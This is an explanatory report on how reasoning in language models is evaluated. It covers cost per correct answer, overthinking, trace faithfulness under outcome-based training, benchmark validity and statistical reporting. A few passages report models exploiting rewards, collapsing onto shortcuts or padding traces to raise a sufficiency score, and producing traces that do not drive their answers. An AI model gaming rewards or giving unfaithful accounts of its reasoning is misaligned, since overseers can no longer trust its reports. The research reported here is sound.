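Wider search, repeated attempts and longer checks can improve a system's results, but they use more computing, so users have to decide how much computing an improvement is worth. Training a model for one aim can also make it worse at another.

### Tokens, money and time

Developers usually charge by the token, so users pay for a reasoning trace even if they never read it. But a model with a higher price per token can still cost less to use. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times its price for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a coding index at about 60% of the cost, mainly because it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the index.

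The cost of a single model also depends on its setting. Artificial Analysis lists five settings for GPT-6 Astra, with costs that differ by up to a factor of four. The cheapest costs $0.82 per task. At the highest setting, the model writes about 54 tokens per second, so a trace of 20,000 tokens takes around six minutes. Running several attempts at the same time increases the cost but adds little to the waiting time.

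Suppose model X is right 90% of the time and uses 20,000 tokens per question, while model Y is right 85% of the time and uses 2,000. X needs about 22,200 tokens per correct answer and Y about 2,350. By this measure Y is far better, but the measure treats a wrong answer as merely useless, when it may do harm. Let E be the cost of an error, expressed in tokens. The expected total cost per question is then

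X: 20,000 + 0.10E

Y: 2,000 + 0.15E.

X is the better choice if 0.05E is greater than 18,000, so E, the cost of an error in tokens, must be more than 360,000. At $50 per million tokens, that is $18, which is more than a wrong answer in a pub quiz costs but can be far less than the cost of a wrong drug dose.

The comparison changes if the user can check answers. If Y's attempts are independent, a single retry after each failure raises its success rate to almost 98%, and Y still uses only 2,300 tokens on average.

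A graph of accuracy against budget cannot settle the choice between X and Y, because X is more accurate and Y is cheaper. To compare such systems, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a price on errors, delays and abstentions. They found that reasoning models were the better choice on difficult mathematics questions once a mistake cost more than one cent. They conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually pay for the most powerful model. That advice depends on how many errors the stronger model prevents. The threshold is much higher for X and Y, because X costs 90 cents more per question and prevents only five errors per hundred questions.

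### Overthinking

Accuracy usually rises with trace length at first, but it can later fall. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the curve as often an inverted U. One explanation is that every further step brings another chance of error, so a model that already has the right answer may lose it by continuing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) credits this explanation to Wu and colleagues, who also found that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

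Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, but this alone does not show that length causes errors, because hard questions produce both. A trace can also be long because the model keeps switching approaches before making progress on any of them, a pattern researchers call underthinking.

Overthinking is easiest to see on simple questions. In one example from *CODA* (2026), which trains models to match their effort to a problem's difficulty, a boy finds 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps at a park, and the model must work out how many more wrappers than caps he found. The problem also includes the size of his whole collection, which is irrelevant. The answer takes one subtraction, but models with ordinary outcome-based training often restate such problems and elaborate on the irrelevant details.

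*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the point in each trace where the model had settled on its final answer. Across five models, 41% to 52% of the tokens came after that point. Not all of these tokens were wasted, because a check that confirms an answer looks redundant only after it has been done.

Overthinking can waste tokens without reducing accuracy much. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports overthinking rates of 41% to 74% for six models, with accuracy losses of 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points. The rate was highest on the MATH benchmark, at 79%, but accuracy there fell by only 1.8 points. On GPQA Diamond, the rate was 61% and accuracy fell by 17 points. Those questions are multiple-choice, so a model that keeps changing its answer may sometimes guess the right option and then switch to a wrong one. But *Thinking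 Past the Answer* (2026) found harmful overthinking more often on questions without answer options, so it is unclear in which format overthinking does more harm.

### Outcome-based training and the trace

Under outcome-based training, a model can earn the full reward with a trace that contributes nothing. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They cut a trace of T tokens short after k tokens, made the model answer, and recorded p_k, the probability it gave to its original answer. The causal importance of the trace is

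CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over every cutting point and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A second measure, sufficiency, asks whether another model reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. A program first deletes the stated answer from the trace.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small Sudoku. The causal importance of the reasoning trace fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. The model could often learn a task without writing a trace. Where both measures ended low, training with a trace gave slightly lower accuracy than training the model to answer directly. On the other tasks, training with a trace gave accuracy about 18 points higher.

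Overthinking can also lower causal importance. If a model reaches its answer in the first tenth of a trace and spends the rest checking it, the score will be low even though the first tenth was essential. A score near zero is much better evidence than a low score that the trace did not affect the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty write that outcome-based training reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while maintaining accuracy. They take the figure from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which compared different training stages of two 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the share of test cases that counted as faithful.

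| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Outcome-based only | 58.7% | – |
| Supervised, then outcome-based | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The 10 to 14 points are the differences between the second and last rows. When MiMo received outcome-based training without the supervised stage, its score hardly changed, although the test covered a smaller share of the questions for that version. Two models are too few to support a general claim about outcome-based training.

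Like simpler tests that plant a mistake in a trace, this test can also fail a model for catching the mistake. Han and colleagues start the model's trace with a faulty argument for a wrong answer and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model must change its conclusion or answer, and it must explain any switch between the answer its reasoning supports and the one it gives. A model that openly identifies the mistake and keeps its original answer therefore fails. Training that makes a model better at catching errors could lower its score. This is probably not the main cause of the fall, since most failures across the 12 models in the wider study came from unexplained switches.

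Basu and Chakraborty's experiment suggests the opposite, because the models they classed as trained by reinforcement learning relied most on their individual steps. But they compared different companies' models, which differ in much more than this training. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model, so their evidence about the effect of training is better. Basu and Chakraborty also found that models that relied more on their steps were more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it was attached to their own reasoning. If that pattern holds for more models, a model that follows its written reasoning closely may also be easier to mislead.

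### Six kinds of trustworthiness

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and robustness to unfamiliar questions. The reasoning models were trained by supervised learning on reasoning traces, by reinforcement learning, or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's output. The table shows average results for prompts not designed to provoke bad behaviour.

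| Measure | Ordinary models | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to make a moral judgment | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusals on events after the training data ends (higher is better) | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

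The study's summary chart shows a decline on all six dimensions, but it combines results from different models, so it does not show that any one model became worse in every way. The safety result comes from distilled models, the stereotyping result from models trained by reinforcement learning, and the other four from supervised models. Distillation, for example, improved privacy. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal personal data, distilled models leaked it in 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for ordinary models and 82.7% for supervised ones.

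The supervised models' moral judgments are also hard to interpret. The models refused most of the questions, so their low accuracy may reflect refusals more than poor judgment. Their refusal rate and accuracy add up to more than 100%, so some responses apparently counted as both refusals and correct answers.

The study suggests that the damage comes from a general drift away from the ordinary model's behaviour, measured by how much the probabilities of responses change. But on the toxicity prompts, a distilled model drifted slightly further than one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346 on the study's scale), even though distilled models were less toxic on average. The amount of drift is therefore a poor predictor of harm. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the effects may differ in the largest systems.

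### Scoring faithfulness and efficiency together

A short trace can be misleading, and a long one can be an honest record of a detour. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, therefore score the two properties separately but from the same data. A language model first maps which earlier steps each step of a trace needs. Liu and colleagues then measure how much the tested model's prediction of each step depends on what came before. If D is the total dependence,

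unfaithfulness = D_hidden / D and inefficiency = D_off-path / D.

D_hidden is dependence on earlier steps that the map does not list as support. D_off-path is the dependence of steps that never lead to the answer. In the tax problem, a model might calculate the taxpayer's monthly income and never use it. If that step accounts for 2 of 10 units of dependence, inefficiency is 20%, no matter how short the step is.

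The scores mostly changed as intended. When Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to avoid redundant reasoning, its inefficiency on MATH fell from 35.6% to 17.7%. When they privately gave it an answer and told it not to mention this, unfaithfulness at the final step rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. Neither score was consistently related to correctness, so a tester cannot infer inefficiency or unfaithfulness from accuracy.

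They then tried to improve both efficiency and faithfulness. Standard training on the model's own correct solutions raised the inefficiency of Qwen3-4B on MATH from 13.3% to 16.8%. A joint method, which deletes off-path steps and trains the model to predict each step from its stated support, brought inefficiency down to 11.8% with slightly higher accuracy than standard training. The evidence that the joint method helps faithfulness is weaker. Unfaithfulness was 17.3% before training, 19.8% after standard training and 18.3% after the joint method. The two methods differ by less than two standard errors, and neither made the model more faithful than it was before training.

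Some inefficiency can be useful, because off-path steps include reasonable ideas that failed. A student reading a finished solution may not need them, but a chemist can save weeks by knowing which catalysts a system has already ruled out.

### A system that cannot have all three properties

Better training cannot remove every conflict. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of these properties:

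- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose a system A judges whether computer programs eventually stop, and assume for simplicity that A always responds and uses no randomness. We can then write a program G that asks A whether G stops. G runs forever if A answers "G stops", and stops at once if A gives any other response.

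An accurate A cannot answer "G stops", because that answer would make G run forever. It cannot answer "G never stops" either, because then G would stop. So A has to abstain, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G stops. That person has solved a problem that A can never solve, so A is not human-level.

Trust matters because it supplies the premise that A is accurate. Without that premise, a person can prove only that G stops if A is accurate. A might be able to prove this too, but if A announced that G stops, the announcement would be false.

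People can face the same difficulty. Someone who never says anything false has to stay silent when asked, "Will you answer this question with 'no'?", because both "yes" and "no" would be false. An onlooker who trusts them knows that the correct answer is "no". Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines in general.

Improving A does not solve the problem. A new version could answer the question about G, but someone could then write a program that queries the new version about the program itself. Letting A give probabilities is not enough either. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that even if A's probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the truth, A must always abstain on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

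Other relaxations do avoid the contradiction. If people have strong evidence that A is accurate but do not assume it, they can no longer prove that G stops, so A's failure to answer does not put it below human level. The result also does not apply if "human-level" means matching people on a kind of problem that never refers to A. A hospital's dose checker could be accurate, trusted and as capable as any pharmacist, because the correct dose never depends on the checker's output. The theorem matters more for an AI system that verifies programs, since some of those may call the system itself. Panigrahy and Sharan extend their result to checking whether a program ever does something harmful.

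### Conflicts that better training can reduce

Unlike the limit in the theorem, the loss of useful traces under outcome-based training seems avoidable. For eight of the tasks with the worst traces, Yu and colleagues trained the model on a few examples of a stronger model's reasoning before outcome-based training. With 64 examples, causal importance after outcome-based training was about 0.4 rather than 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 rather than less than 0.1. Accuracy rose too. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both measures, at about the same accuracy and without any examples from a stronger model.

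A reward for good reasoning can fail if the model finds an easy way to get it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) rewarded vision-language models only when the answer was right and the trace supported it, but training collapsed onto shortcuts. A model could also raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the trace, so Yu and colleagues measured sufficiency again after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

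Other methods have improved several properties together. *FaithRL* (2026), which rewards faithful steps, raised correct answers by 1.6 points and cut hallucinations by 4.7 points on average compared with other outcome-based methods. Sun and colleagues report that ReFIne made traces more faithful, improved confidence estimates, and made reasoning slightly more efficient. Protecting rare solutions during training also reduced the trade-off between first-attempt success and pass@k.

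These results show that the earlier models fell short of the best possible combination of properties, but not that the trade-offs would disappear in a model that reached it. Some methods also improve two properties but worsen a third. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, studied systems that send a question to a small model first and to a larger one only if necessary. When the small model could decline a question without passing it on, costs fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, but the overall system declined 4.1% more often. A bank with staff to handle the declined cases might accept that trade-off, while a user with nobody else to ask might prefer to pay for the larger model.

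## How should a test of reasoning be designed and reported?

A bank deciding whether fewer errors are worth more abstentions relies on published test scores. Those scores can mislead the bank if the test does not measure the ability it is named after, or if the difference between two systems comes from chance or unreported settings.

### What makes a test valid?

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability its makers claim to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Suppose a company publishes a test of tax reasoning. To justify the name, it would need:

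- a definition of what counts (applying a written rule to a new taxpayer) and what does not (remembering last year's rates)
- questions that sample the whole range of rules and taxpayers, including cases that are hard to collect
- agreement with other measures of the same ability, such as tax officials' grades for the same systems (convergent validity)
- separation from measures of different abilities, such as general knowledge (discriminant validity)

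Most benchmark papers supply only part of this evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 conference articles that introduced language-model benchmarks (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). Of these articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

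The review also shows how a sample of questions can be too narrow. AIME contestants may not use calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore little evidence of how it handles awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. GSM8K's makers say that its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension, which a tester could measure separately.

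### Do reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks agreed and which differed. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed as closely as rankings on two reasoning benchmarks, so it would be hard to tell from the rankings alone which benchmarks were meant to measure reasoning.

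This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Larger models may be better at both, and the analysis did not control for general ability. For many of the tests, Desai and colleagues also told models to give only the answer, which may have kept some from writing out their reasoning.

The format of a test can matter more than its subject. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Some tests also seem to be mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning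 benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

### RQEval: six scores and what they share

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, present RQEval, which gives each model six scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | How RQEval calculates it |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of final answers that match the key |
| Consistency | Agreement between the final answers of three attempts |
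| Robustness | Share of correct answers that survive three kinds of rewording |
| Efficiency | Correctness combined with the brevity of the response |
| Coherence | Share of neighbouring sentences that a small classifier does not mark as contradictory |
| Stability | Similarity between the written reasoning of three attempts |

They tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Phi-2, on 975 questions. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of everyday knowledge) and a set they wrote. This gave 28 observations, one for each model on each benchmark, which they used to see which scores rise and fall together.

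The first four scores were correlated, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.93. Part of this correlation comes from the formulas. A wrong answer earns no efficiency points however short it is, so a model's efficiency can never exceed its correctness. Robustness counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. Consistency has no such link in its formula, but a model that can answer a question correctly will tend to repeat the answer.

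Coherence had no statistically significant correlation with any other score. Şenol and colleagues conclude that it adds information beyond correctness, but a random number assigned to each model would most likely show no significant correlation either. To show that the score measures a separate ability, they would need evidence that it agrees with some other measure of coherence. They cite an earlier study by Becerra-Monsalve and colleagues, but its results are discouraging, since automatic scores of this type had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgements.

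A weak measure can hide a real relationship. Suppose true coherence has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness, and the automatic score has a correlation of 0.45 with true coherence. If the rest of the automatic score is unrelated to correctness, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. Şenol and colleagues report a 95% interval of −0.44 to 0.29 for the correlation between coherence and correctness. That interval includes 0.27, so their data cannot rule out this scenario.

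Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces random errors in the score but not systematic ones, of which this method has several. The classifier compares only neighbouring sentences, so it can miss errors that are carried forward consistently. For example, a model may write that the taxable income is 21,000 when it should be 20,000, then correctly take 20% of 21,000 without contradicting itself. A model that notices its mistake and corrects it may lose points for contradicting the earlier line. A one-sentence response automatically gets full marks. Phi-2 was the least accurate model (42.6%) but had the highest coherence score (0.86), perhaps only because its text contained little that the classifier could flag. A noisy or misdirected measure explains this result at least as well as an ability separate from accuracy does. Planting contradictions in sound traces, and having people rate a sample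 of the traces, would help decide between these explanations.

### What a combined score loses

RQEval also combines the six scores into a weighted average, with seven sets of weights for uses such as medical triage. This average can hide serious errors, such as a wrong dose, behind high scores for qualities such as coherence. With the medical weights, Claude Haiku 4.5 gets 0.83, although it answered 22% of the questions wrongly.

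Weighting the six scores equally isn't neutral either, because four of them correlate with correctness. Two-thirds of the weight therefore goes to closely related results.

Claude Haiku 4.5 came first under all seven sets of weights. The order of the other models changed only under the weights for small devices, which put 50% on efficiency. Gemini 2.5 Flash then passed DeepSeek-V3 by 0.662 to 0.657, and Phi-2 narrowly passed Qwen2.5-1.5B. Şenol and colleagues take this as a sign that the best model depends on the use. But RQEval measures the length of each response relative to the same model's shortest and longest responses. If a model wrote ten times as many tokens on every question and got the same answers right, its efficiency score would not change. The new order therefore does not show which model needs fewer resources to run on a small device.

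A user with firm requirements would do better to set a minimum score for each one, reject any system that misses one, and then compare the rest on cost or speed. Developers can make this possible by publishing each score separately. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason.

### How uncertain is a score?

Suppose a model answers 21 of 30 questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error of the score is then

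√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 16 points, on either side of the 70% result, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%.

Even this margin is too narrow for a small test. If the model got all 30 questions right, the formula would give a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which supposed 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 52% to 83% for 21 out of 30, and 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

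Repeated runs remove only part of the uncertainty. A score depends on which questions the testers chose and on how the model's answers vary between attempts, and K attempts per question reduce only the second source:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between attempts / K) / n.

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between attempts at the same question is 1/6. With 30 such questions, the margin of error is about 18 points for one attempt at each question and 13 points for four. It stays above 10 points however many attempts the tester makes, so a margin of 10 points or less requires more questions.

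Counting repeated attempts at the same question as independent results would make the margin of error too small. One solution is to resample by question. A program draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all the attempts at each. It calculates the score, repeats this process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Bowyer and colleagues found that this range is also somewhat too narrow when there are few questions. Results for questions about the same text also need to be grouped. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, grouping the results by passage tripled the standard error.

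### Comparing two models

The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so a tester can measure the difference between two models more precisely by comparing them question by question. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 72. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of 12 points and could easily be chance. But if the models differ on only ten questions, with A right on nine of them and B on one, a paired comparison reduces the margin to about 6 points, so A is probably better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

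Some published gains disappear when other researchers repeat the test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small mathematics models on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, moved scores by 5 to 15 points. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from outcome-based training. Over ten runs, the model they started from averaged 28.7%, and the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, improved to 37.0% and kept an advantage on AIME 2025, so the retest is evidence against particular claims rather than this kind of training in general. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks.

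Large benchmarks can also produce false gains. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared a model with and without instructions to act as a member of a particular profession. On 280 questions, the differences in three runs were +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points. A researcher who stopped after the first run would have reported a gain of 1.8 points.

Some tests are more stable. *DERELAB* (2026), which generates problems about rules with exceptions, gave eight models 20 sets of questions and found that differences between the sets accounted for very little of the variation in scores. This makes the test repeatable, at least at the easy level used for this check, but a repeatable test can still measure something irrelevant to reasoning.

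### What to fix and disclose

The software that runs a model can change its score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a study by Pape and colleagues that ran one reasoning model with five such programs and kept the prompts, settings and hardware the same. The model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points. Only about 36% of papers that released no code named the program used.

The token budget can determine whether a model finishes. With RQEval's usual limit of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out before it reached an answer, so Şenol and colleagues raised its limit to 1,024. Testers should report the number of tokens used as well as the setting they requested. When *Scientific Agents* requested minimal reasoning, the provider's model still produced reasoning tokens. Testers should also report which tools the model could use, because a model that can run a program needs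 to set up a calculation but not carry it out.

A score from one attempt is not comparable with a score from the best of sixteen. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends keeping every candidate answer, along with the rules for stopping and for choosing the final one. The exact prompts also matter, including the baseline prompt. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much 29 models gained from writing out their reasoning. The models' ranking by gain depended on whether the baseline only asked for a bare answer or forced one by cutting the response short.

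If a judge model does the scoring, the report should name the model's version and include its full instructions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95 tasks 23 times with the same configuration, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent varied between runs, and so did the judge, which wrote new grading criteria each time. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), changing the judge model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points on a classification task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. It recommends a small pilot with different judges and prompts to estimate the true margin of error.

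Testers also need to check the answer key, which can contain errors, and the program that applies it. An early version of RQEval's scorer looked for the correct answer anywhere in the response, so it could accept "25" when the correct answer was "5". It also treated two differently worded responses as inconsistent even if they gave the same answer. Şenol and colleagues first found that the ranking changed greatly between different sets of weights, but most of these changes disappeared when they corrected the scoring.

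### Two approaches to reporting

The 23-item checklist in *AI Reasoning Requires Process Validity* reflects Lawrence and Maasch's view that reasoning is the exact application of rules. Researchers who use it must define reasoning for their domain, explain where the system's rules come from and how the system applies them, and either prove any guarantees or state that there are none. They must also justify the construct validity of their tests, measure the process as well as the answers, and avoid misleading claims in titles and marketing.

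Nwadike and colleagues grade reports by the strength of their evidence. A Level 0 report covers only final answers, with the prompts, token limits and tools used. Level 1 adds reasoning traces but does not test them. Level 2 checks the steps and reports two rates: the average share of valid steps per trace, and the share of traces in which every step is valid. If one ten-step trace has no invalid steps and another has one, the rates are 95% and 50%. A model could raise the first rate by adding trivial valid steps, but this would not raise the second.

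Because valid steps can still be unfaithful, Nwadike and colleagues recommend reporting, where possible, how often changing an important step changes the answer as expected. They also suggest plotting accuracy at several token budgets to show how quickly the model reaches correct answers.

The levels are easier than the checklist to apply to a commercial language model. An outside tester can check the model's visible steps but usually cannot tell whether it applied a rule exactly, so many of the answers on the checklist would be "unknown". The checklist is more useful for a system with explicit rules, such as a theorem prover. A hospital that already has a sound dose checker may need only Level 0 evidence, if the test includes enough unusual patients. Neither proposal specifically asks for a margin of error, but the recommendations from Bean and colleagues do.

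The template below combines the three, with invented results for the tax assistant.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Applies a new income-tax law to individuals; not tested on companies |
| Questions | 300 new cases under an invented law, 60 of them close to a tax threshold |
| Answer key | Two accountants solved every case separately and resolved disagreements |
| System | Model version, test date, software and hardware; calculator allowed, no web access |
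| Budget | Limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt; average use 2,100 |
| Prompt and attempts | Full prompt published; five attempts per case, all counted |
| Scoring | A program compares the amounts; no judge model |
| Result | 82% correct; 95% interval from 78% to 86%, resampled by case |
| Comparison | 5 points better than the previous version on the same cases; 95% interval from 2 to 8 |
| Process evidence | 97% of steps valid; 79% of traces valid throughout; faithfulness not tested |
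| Main errors | Uses the old tax-free amount; overlooks a second employer |
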